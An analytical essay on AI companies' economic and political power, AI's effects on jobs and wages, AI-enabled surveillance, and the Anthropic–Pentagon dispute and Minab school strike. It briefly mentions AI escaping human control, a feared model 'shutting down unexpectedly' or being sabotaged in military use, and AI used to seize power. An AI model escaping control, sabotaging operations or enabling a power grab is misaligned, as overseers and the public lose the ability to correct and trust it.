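
A developer also has to reach users. Google has built its model Gemini into its search engine, and Microsoft is pushing its assistant, Copilot, on the businesses that already buy its office software. Neither company needs the best model to gain users this way. An office that already pays for Microsoft's word processor may use Copilot simply because it is built in, while a start-up with a better assistant has to persuade that office to adopt a separate product.

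### How customers and governments come to depend

Suppose a hospital moves its appointments and records onto one company's AI. After two years the data is on that company's servers, a dozen other programs connect to the AI, and few staff remember the old procedure. If the company doubles its price, the hospital will probably pay, because switching would take months and might put patients at risk.

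Governments can end up in the same position. The AI Now Institute said that many national governments turned to Big Tech's infrastructure for basic functions during the pandemic. It warned that such companies become single points of failure, so a fault at one can stop the work of everyone who relies on it.

People can also depend on the AI industry without using AI. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* notes that seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so anyone whose pension follows the index depends partly on how AI does. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in late October 2026, fears about the companies' spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index that leans toward technology, by $1 trillion.

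Electricity customers carry some of the risk too. Utilities are building power plants and lines for data centers whose minimum contracts last about two years on average. If a data center leaves early, the utility's other customers may have to pay for plants and lines it no longer needs. The AI Now Institute says household electricity bills in Georgia had already risen 37% after six increases in less than two years, and it blames demand from data centers.

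### From dependence to political influence

A government that fears a crash, or wants to stay ahead of China, has reasons to help AI companies even without lobbying. *The Big AI State* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, quotes a post in which President Trump partly credited AI spending for what he called the world's "HOTTEST" economy. It responds that no one knows how AI is affecting growth. But if a president treats the spending itself as a success, any rule that slows it will look like damage to the economy.

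The AI Now Institute argues that the race with China makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Apollo program. It also argues that protecting a country's monopolies doesn't necessarily make the country more competitive.

Companies also seek political influence directly. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) accuses the US government of neglecting antitrust law, which limits monopolies, and of letting AI investors shape federal policy from within. It says this has created a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail". AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* says the industry supports political allies "financially or otherwise".

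In the weeks around the US midterm elections of November 2026, the AI Now Institute criticized an essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer as an attempt to shape the 2028 election. It also objected when Palantir, which sells data software to governments and armies, hired a former Democratic senator while facing scrutiny from the new Congress.

Campaign money, essays and well-connected employees show that companies want influence, but not that they get what they want, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise. Days after the midterms, one of the institute's fellows joined a panel titled "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy". In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, despite the company's resources. The industry has done better with federal officials. In 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites for data centers, according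 to the AI Now Institute, and the administration cited AI's need for electricity when it ordered more coal mining. The last two steps of the argument therefore seem well supported for federal subsidies, but much less so for local votes and the courts.

It also matters who inside a company gets to use its influence. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes a plan that gives the buyers almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do so without losing that vote. Their control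 ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

This counts against the image of start-ups as barnacles, because a company that wanted its backers to buy it would be unlikely to entrench its founders' control. But it supports the broader worry about concentration, because outside shareholders who can't force the founders to drop a safety rule that costs money also can't remove them for misusing the company's power. A later section considers whether such a small group could use capable AI to seize power outright.

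### Open models, rival labs and falling prices

Open-weight models are difficult to reconcile with this argument, which implies that the leading firms should be hard to catch. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. The best American one, from Amazon, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

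A lag this short weakens the claim that cost keeps everyone else out, and it limits how dependent a customer has to become. The hospital from the earlier example could threaten to download a slightly older model and run it elsewhere. That threat is less useful to someone who needs the best model, such as a security team whose attackers already have it. It is also unclear how independent the followers are. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap rival to OpenAI's best model in January 2025, many people believed it had been trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If open models are mostly trained on the outputs of closed ones, they can follow the leaders closely but can't replace them.

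Open models do less to weaken the owners of chips and clouds, because the models still need hardware to run on. On the day NVIDIA's shares fell nearly 17% over DeepSeek, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The AI Now Institute explained that cheap models favor whoever owns the data centers and the products that use them. It also predicted that higher demand would cancel out any savings from efficiency. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that they spend more in total. NVIDIA's data center revenue has since doubled in a year, which is consistent with the prediction. In November NVIDIA announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer, so the dominant chip company may soon own a major platform for sharing open models.

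Competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has a similar effect to open models. A customer who can switch has less to fear from any one developer, and developers who compete on price keep less of the money. But rivals can still want the same things from government. Oil companies compete for drivers but lobby together for drilling rights, and AI companies that compete for customers may all want cheap electricity and quick permits for data centers. Competition is therefore better evidence against any one company's power than against the industry's.

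The institute's argument about falling prices also has a weakness. The institute argues that cloud companies win if computing stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become efficient, because their costs fall. To support this, the institute needs to name an outcome in which the companies lose. The obvious one is a slump that leaves them with data centers nobody wants. The institute says that they could use the buildings for ordinary cloud storage or cancel their leases, but it admits that the specialized AI equipment is hard to reuse. The sell-off in October suggests that investors think the companies can lose.

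### What capability adds

Much of this mechanism requires only that people believe AI is capable or soon will be. Investors will pay for data centers because they expect AI to be profitable, even if it isn't yet. Microsoft can add Copilot to its software whether or not customers asked for it. Pension savers and electricity customers carry the risk however capable the models are. Politicians will subsidize an industry they think will beat China, and the largest companies can pay their lobbyists with revenue from search, advertising and online shopping.

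AI capability adds most to corporate power by making customers dependent. A customer whose software makes too many mistakes can cancel the contract, though it may lose money and be embarrassed. If the software works, the customer reorganizes around it and gradually loses the ability to do without it. Governments and employers that let software do more of their work will find its suppliers harder to refuse, and employers' staff will also lose bargaining power. Belief in the technology can fund the first few years of this, but after that the software has to be useful to someone.

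This is why critics with opposite views of the technology can object to the same companies. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that a speculative bubble is inflating fears of superintelligence. He borrows the economist David McWilliams's phrase "digital lettuce" for AI chips, because they lose their value quickly. But he also lists power concentration among AI's observable harms. Garrison Lovely fears nearly the opposite in *Obsolete*, that the companies will succeed in replacing human workers. Both could oppose a tax break for a new data center, but they should expect different outcomes.

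| | If AI is mostly a bubble | If AI is transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Spending collapses when investors lose patience | Customers' payments cover more and more of the cost |
| AI start-ups | They run out of money or sell themselves to cloud companies | Some grow as powerful as their backers |
| Customers | They cancel contracts and go back to older methods | They can no longer manage without AI |
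| Governments | Companies ask them for a bailout | They rely on the companies to do their own work |
| The danger in waiting | The public pays for more of the losses | The companies become too useful to confront |

The 2026 evidence on demand fits the right-hand column better, but spending is still an open question. NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and whether that proves farsighted or reckless depends on whether orders keep growing.

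The two forecasts also affect how critics can rank harms. Critics who expect AI to become indispensable can't dismiss loss of control on the ground that AI is weak, because their forecast assumes AI strong enough to run a large part of the economy. Those who expect a crash can still make that argument, but they have less reason to think that the companies' power will keep growing.

Even a crash in AI stocks might not break up that power, and it wouldn't prove that the technology had failed. The AI Now Institute recalls that after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, owners sold underused data centers to private equity firms, which cashed out when cloud computing boomed in 2006. The internet still transformed the economy. After an AI crash, the buyers with the most cash would probably include the companies that already own the cloud platforms.

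## How AI takes work and weakens workers

An employer that reorganizes around AI depends more on its AI supplier and less on its staff. Critics describe two outcomes for the staff. In one, AI does the work badly, but managers impose it anyway to cut pay and make people work faster. In the other, AI does the work so well that employers stop needing people.

### Worse jobs and lost jobs

In Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025), Alex Hanna explains why she and Emily Bender expect AI to make jobs worse instead of replacing them. She says AI tools rarely replace a whole job, but managers imagine them replacing many of its tasks. Companies use this idea to justify layoffs, then rehire the same people as gig workers or find somebody else in the supply chain to do the work. People still do the work, but with less security and probably for less money.

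In *Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely fears that nobody will need people to do the work at all. That requires AI that can do the work, which Bender and Hanna deny, so a critic can't hold both views about the same task at the same time. The essay in Transformer called the combination "practically Cubist" because it means managers are filling your role with something that can't do it.

Both can be true at different times, though. Suppose an agency starts using translation software that produces clumsy drafts. It pays its translators a lower rate to fix them, even though this takes nearly as long as translating from scratch. Five years later the drafts no longer need fixing, and the agency stops giving the translators work. A critic can consistently predict that whole sequence, but only by accepting that the software will get much better.

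A critic who predicts that AI will replace most office workers must expect it to work toward a goal for days, notice its own mistakes and act without asking permission at every step. Safety researchers worry about the same abilities, so a critic who makes this prediction and still gives loss of control a low priority needs some reason other than AI being too weak. The same is true of a critic who expects AI companies to become indispensable.

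### How unreliable AI makes jobs worse

*Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026), a primer that Data & Society published in April, is the fullest recent account of how AI makes jobs worse. It draws on existing research, press reports and 15 interviews with 21 experts on fields such as warehousing, health care, journalism and call centers.

The critics start with efficiency, which they say employers define to suit themselves. Executives at Meta told employees to use AI to work "five times faster". If the tool makes a programmer only 10% faster, the rest of the speedup has to come from longer hours or skipped checks. Even a tool that does save time may leave no one better off. For example, health insurers use AI to deny claims faster, and hospitals use it to write appeals against the denials.

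Budget cuts make AI attractive to schools, hospitals and public agencies that can't afford enough staff. The primer cites the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, who compares this to the 2010s, when educational institutions cut staff on the promise that online courses would replace professors. The jobs never came back even though the courses failed, which makes it hard to sort critics neatly by what they think of the technology. The same can happen wherever an employer is willing to let the service get worse. But if the work is left undone rather than done well by a machine, students or patients may eventually demand the people back.

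AI can also lower the skill a job officially requires, which lets an employer pay less for it. The Washington Post said it would hire more "nonprofessional writers" and have an AI editor coach them. A few months later it made mass layoffs among its professional staff, though that doesn't show that the AI editor caused them. Mateescu and colleagues also describe human resources departments acquiring AI agents that can change people's pay or fire them. A worker who wants to challenge such a decision may struggle to find out who made it.

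Critics argue that the harm is worst in jobs that society already undervalues, many of them done by women and people of color. Kawakami (2026) argues in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work* that in teaching, social work and home health care, failing AI is a more immediate problem than lost jobs. Developers who underrate a job build a tool on a simplified idea of it. The tool then fails, which helps keep the job's status low.

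Workers with a strong contract can challenge AI tools that do poor work. An arbitrator ruled that Politico's managers had broken the AI terms of their union contract by introducing AI tools that didn't meet journalistic standards. The workers won, but this argument protects them only while the tools fall short. To keep its members employed after the software meets the standard, a union will have to bargain over something else, such as staffing levels or a share of the savings.

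The primer shows how these harms happen better than it shows how often they do. Its interviews, from mid-2025, were mostly with people who study or represent workers. Its statement that most companies have struggled to find viable uses for the latest AI is harder to defend now that demand for AI at the big cloud companies is strong.

### The people who train the models

AI companies need people to label images and text, rate a model's answers and review disturbing material. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023), TIME reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, read and labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter to recognize them.

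Bender and Hanna connect these workers to the threat of being replaced by AI. In a passage of *The AI Con* that Eye magazine quotes in its review, they write that executives who make this threat are implicitly threatening to replace you with stolen data and overworked people. This fairly describes part of the supply chain. But AI differs from outsourcing because a model can learn from one person's labels and then answer millions of requests, while an outsourced worker has to do the task again for every customer.

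Professionals now supply training material too, often without choosing to. Mateescu and colleagues report that several start-ups have built copies of websites such as Gmail and Airbnb where AI agents can practice office work. They also cite the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, who uses the term "captured capital" for data about workers that has value to an employer beyond managing them. For example, a customer service agent whose recorded calls train a chatbot has helped build a competitor and probably won't be paid for it.

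A better model that reliably recognizes violent text could spare labelers from reading it all day, but they would also lose the income. Critics who object only to the working conditions should welcome this, but those who object to the lost wages shouldn't, unless the labelers have other jobs available.

### A simple model of automation and wages

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, uses economists' standard approach to lost work. It treats production as a collection of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Machines displace labor when they take over tasks that people were paid to do.

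In the simplest form of the model, every task receives an equal share of total spending. If machines do a share *I* of the tasks, their owners receive *I* of the economy's output and workers receive the remaining 1 − *I*. Call total output *Y* and the number of workers *L*. The average wage is then:

wage = (1 − *I*) × *Y* / *L*

Suppose machines do 40% of tasks and each worker accounts for $100,000 of output. Workers get 60% of that, so the wage is $60,000. Now automation rises to 50% of tasks, which cuts labor's share to 50%. If output per worker doesn't change, the wage falls to $50,000. Output per worker has to grow by 20%, to $120,000, to keep the wage at $60,000.

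The requirement gets steeper as automation spreads:

| Tasks that machines do | Labor's share of output | Output per worker that keeps the wage at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | $100,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $120,000 |
| 70% | 30% | $200,000 |
| 90% | 10% | $600,000 |
| 99% | 1% | $6,000,000 |

Growth on that scale may be possible if AI is good enough. Wages could then hold steady or even rise while almost all income went to the owners of machines. Workers would still lose most of their bargaining power, since a strike matters less when people do only 1% of the tasks. They might also lose political influence, which a later section discusses.

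Whether automation raises output enough depends on how much better or cheaper the machine is than the person. If AI takes over another tenth of all tasks, accounting for a tenth of spending, but does them only 5% more cheaply, total costs fall by about half a percent. That is far less than the 20% gain in the example, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as investment in more machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call tools like this "so-so technologies" because they displace people without making anyone much richer.

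AI can reduce wages without being impressive, because it only has to be slightly cheaper than the worker. This gives critics of weak AI a better argument than the claim that it can't do the job. For a given set of tasks, mediocre AI is worse for wages than excellent AI, but excellent AI will probably be used for other tasks too.

There is some evidence that the savings are large, at least for some firms. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) finds that firms are substituting AI for labor and estimates that AI costs 20 to 25 times less. If the quality is similar, output could grow a lot. Stevens warns against concluding that AI will replace labor across the economy, because firms may need more people to deploy and maintain AI systems while they cut other work.

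Those would be new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo also include in their model. If new tasks for people lifted labor's share from 50% back to 55%, output per worker would need to grow by only 9% to keep the wage at $60,000. This is largely why economists tend to be calmer about automation than the people it threatens. But a new task helps workers only as long as people do it better or more cheaply than machines. If AI can learn new tasks as fast as people can, inventing more won't restore labor's share.

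The simple model also leaves out bottlenecks. It assumes spending on each task stays in proportion, but when one step gets cheap, customers may spend more on the steps that only people can do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of radiologists. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. Hospitals can now choose from more than 500 approved AI imaging products, but they are short of radiologists. An aging population explains part of the demand. But radiologists also compare scans with a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report, and faster scan-reading doesn't remove those tasks.

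### What the employment studies found

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Occupations are sorted into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up. The paper then compares how employment has changed across these groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

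Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the group most exposed to AI, so there was no sign of mass job loss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

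Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users hand tasks over to Claude, but was flat or rising where users mostly work through tasks with it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say themselves that none of this proves AI caused the decline. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when they account for how many people in each occupation have degrees. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. But that can't explain all of it, because by November 2022 those occupations were back to roughly their 2018–2019 position relative to others, and then they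 kept falling.

In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 exposed occupations they studied, including accountants, software developers and teachers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of earnings and hours. It compared how much adopters' earnings and hours changed after chatbots arrived with how much those of similar non-adopters changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The results ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time, and little of that showed up in pay.

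The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), again found effects close to zero, this time ruling out any above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. It adds that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the American study, but fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

The Danish surveys also count against the view that managers make work worse by imposing AI. Users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots reported more time saved, better work and higher job satisfaction. But 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks for the same employer. The surveys cover mostly office occupations, so they provide no evidence about warehouse workers or home carers, who have less control over their tools.

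In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) reports that US unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations aren't losing jobs faster than others, but they are taking longer to find new ones. This fits the payroll data well.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. A broader measure, which included people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, was nearly two percentage points higher than the unemployment rate, but it hadn't risen significantly either.

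The largest study is Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, which uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They infer from job advertisements which companies have adopted generative AI, then follow those companies' foreign affiliates. The junior share of the workforce fell at these affiliates compared with similar ones elsewhere, mainly because they employed more senior people rather than fewer juniors.

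Total employment still looks healthy. American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Yale's Budget Lab tracks whether workers are moving out of occupations exposed to AI. It found broad stability in the first 33 months after ChatGPT, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's analysis of October 2026 still found no clear signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

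### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers compare different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare firms that adopted chatbots with firms that didn't. Suppose every advertising agency hires fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, whether or not it has bought any AI. Employment in the occupation would fall, but adopters and non-adopters would look the same. They would also look the same if something other than AI caused the fall, so the Danish result should make us less confident that AI is responsible.

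The Danish records also end earlier, in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot that answered questions. The American payroll data continues for another 18 months, into a period when agents could finish tasks that take a skilled person many hours. The Danish records can show that chatbots didn't reduce earnings in Denmark, but they provide little evidence about agents.

Employment in an occupation can also fall without unemployment rising. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café lowers the number of young programmers but isn't unemployed, so her case would show up in the payroll study but not in Fairlie and Wu's. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, similarly suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

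The ADP sample includes too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a gap of about 13 percentage points between the least and most exposed young workers, while a large Census Bureau survey shows a gap of about 2, which could easily be chance. But both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. The decline in those industries is therefore probably real, whatever caused it, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to every young worker in America.

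Several factors other than AI could also explain the gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists pandemic hiring sprees, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers, all of which could affect exposed occupations differently from others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested remote work and found that it explained little of the gap, but other researchers, using data from online professional profiles, found that it explained much more.

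It is easy to choose studies by their conclusions in a literature like this. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 of the publications journalists cite most and counts 13 that find or predict significant displacement. TechEquity criticizes some of the most cited for relying only on data from AI companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid this problem in their main result, which uses payroll data, but their evidence on how people use Claude comes from Anthropic.

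The most likely explanation is that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations while total employment has kept growing. Nobody has established how large the reduction is. Bender and Hanna's prediction that AI will make jobs worse doesn't fit this very well, because the graduates affected were never hired. Lovely's prediction doesn't fit yet either. The damage could still grow, since people learn to do senior jobs by working in junior ones. Mateescu and colleagues point to film and television, where studios may automate the assistant roles that used to lead to a writing career. Recent layoffs there have also reversed gains in diversity, because people from underrepresented groups were concentrated in junior jobs.

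### What AI can do for a freelancer's clients

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a measure of what employers could do next than payroll data, which shows what they have already done. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

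Someone could have cited the 2025 score to support Bender and Hanna's claim that these tools only seem able to do people's work. The 2026 score is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for the kinds of projects in the index.

Freelancers can lose work quite suddenly as a score like this rises. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20 and an expert charges $100 to check the result. A client with 100 projects could try AI on all of them and pay freelancers to do the ones that fail. With a success rate of 2.5%, this would cost about $109,500. Using freelancers from the start would cost $100,000, so the client would have no reason to try AI and freelancers would lose no work. With a success rate of 41.3%, trying AI first would cost about $70,700, and freelancers would lose about two-fifths of the projects. At these prices, AI isn't worth trying until it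 succeeds on 12% of projects, but above that rate every client has a reason to try it.

But the 41.3% is a share of freelance projects, not of jobs. A freelance project comes with a brief, a finished product and an end date. In most jobs, somebody has to work out what the brief should be, deal with the client who changes it and take the blame if the work goes wrong. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, describe most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". An agent that completes two projects out of five may therefore be unable to do any whole job. Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own daily work also suggests this.

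The score also does not account for demand. If websites become much cheaper, more small businesses may order one, and some designers could get more work. It does not cover who is legally responsible for the result or how long an employer takes to reorganize around a new tool.

These are good reasons not to turn a benchmark score into a forecast of unemployment, but a company can still cut jobs when AI can't do any of them in full. Imagine a company with ten analysts whose jobs are all bundles of the kind Garicano and colleagues describe. AI learns to do 40% of each analyst's work. If the company can reorganize the rest and doesn't need more analysis than before, it now needs only six analysts. It can cut the other four jobs without firing anyone, by waiting for four analysts to leave and not hiring graduates to replace them.

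## Surveillance and biased decisions at larger scale

Governments can also use AI to save labor, including the work of watching people. Suppose a security agency wants to read the messages of a million people, and each person's messages take ten minutes a day to read. That is about 167,000 hours of reading a day, or nearly 21,000 staff on eight-hour shifts. No agency would spend that much on people it had no particular reason to suspect. If a model can do the reading for a cent per person a day, the agency can read everyone's messages for $10,000 a day, without first deciding whom to suspect.

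AI also makes it easier to combine records that reveal little on their own, such as a phone's location, a browsing history and a list of contacts, which may be held in separate databases. Such fragments were largely useless until recently because connecting them took "enormous manpower", according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026). American law does little to replace that obstacle. Few laws limit what the government can do with AI, and there are no federal limits on its use of commercially available data, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant.

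### What a better detector changes

People who object to mass surveillance often point out that it accuses the innocent. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are real targets, and a detector catches 99% of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector finds 99 targets, but 1% of the other 999,900 people is about 10,000, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is a target. This happens whenever the targets are rare enough. If *b* is the share of people who are targets, *s* the share of targets the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

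chance that a flagged person is a target = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A better detector changes the result dramatically. The last column assumes that an officer needs ten hours to investigate each flag.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a target | Hours of investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% | about 101,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | about 2,000 |
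| 0.0001% | about 1 | 99% | about 1,000 |

With the first detector, following up every flag would take about 50 officers a year. With the second, one officer could do it.

This calculation is the same whether the targets are planning bombings or organizing a strike. A government that used the first detector to jail strike organizers would have to jail about a hundred bystanders for each organizer, which would be expensive and hard to hide. With the third, it could jail the organizers and almost nobody else. Better AI therefore weakens the objection that surveillance makes mistakes, but strengthens the objection that it gives governments too much power.

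Some systems already have very low error rates. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Its 2025 annual report on live facial recognition recorded ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of about 0.0003%. Eight of the ten people were Black, though ten cases are too few to establish a pattern. The low error rate weakens the objection that the cameras misidentify people, but it doesn't affect the objection that the police shouldn't scan three million faces to look for a few thousand people.

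Errors still matter where officers treat a match as proof. In January 2025 The Washington Post identified at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match, often without basic steps such as checking an alibi. Even 0.01% of a population of 340 million is 34,000 people.

Immigration enforcement in the United States raises both objections. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE agents also have a phone app that identifies people from their faces. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different wrong names for one woman. Fixing that fault would protect people like her but would also let agents reliably identify everyone at a protest.

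### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, over a disagreement about surveillance. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted four AI labs to let the military use their tools for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

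Anthropic's chief executive gave different kinds of reasons for the two refusals. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to run such weapons, but that the weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and he offered to help make the models more reliable. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. His main objection to the weapons should therefore weaken as models improve, but a more reliable Claude would make mass surveillance easier.

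The talks seem to have failed over purchased data. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on The Atlantic and The New York Times, says the Pentagon was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate" that had left it loopholes, but still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data on American citizens. Anthropic did agree to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material that the agency had gathered under the main foreign intelligence law, according to The Spokesman-Review, which also cites the Times.

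President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits all lawful purposes but excludes, among other things, "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

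Critics doubted that these terms would hold. One told Fortune, in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the government from changing the policies the contract refers to. OpenAI answers that the contract ties its models to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed. Techdirt founder Mike Masnick pointed to an executive order that lets agencies collect communications abroad, including any that happen to involve Americans. The March wording may not settle his objection, because it bans "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and this collection is officially neither.

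Courts have so far reached opposite results under two different laws. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

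Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the dispute was more about personalities and politics than principle, and that existing policy on military AI was sufficient. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thought that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well intentioned, should write the rules.

Feldstein's point is awkward for critics whose main concern is corporate power. Congress had set no clear limit on this kind of surveillance, so the strictest limit was a clause in a private company's contract. Critics who want to stop AI companies from dictating to governments have to explain who else would have refused. But the refusal accomplished little by itself. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), an essay warning about both AI surveillance and AI that escapes human control, notes that Elon Musk's xAI also quickly agreed to put its model on classified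 military systems.

### The Maven system and the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the blacklisting, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar signals, drone and satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to hit a target and proposes how to strike it. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

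On the first day, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts range from about 150 to more than 180. Trump blamed Iran, but in March The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) revealed that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes (Lotz, 2026).

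The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so what we know about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters. The military had classified the site as a naval facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that didn't connect to the main targeting database. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

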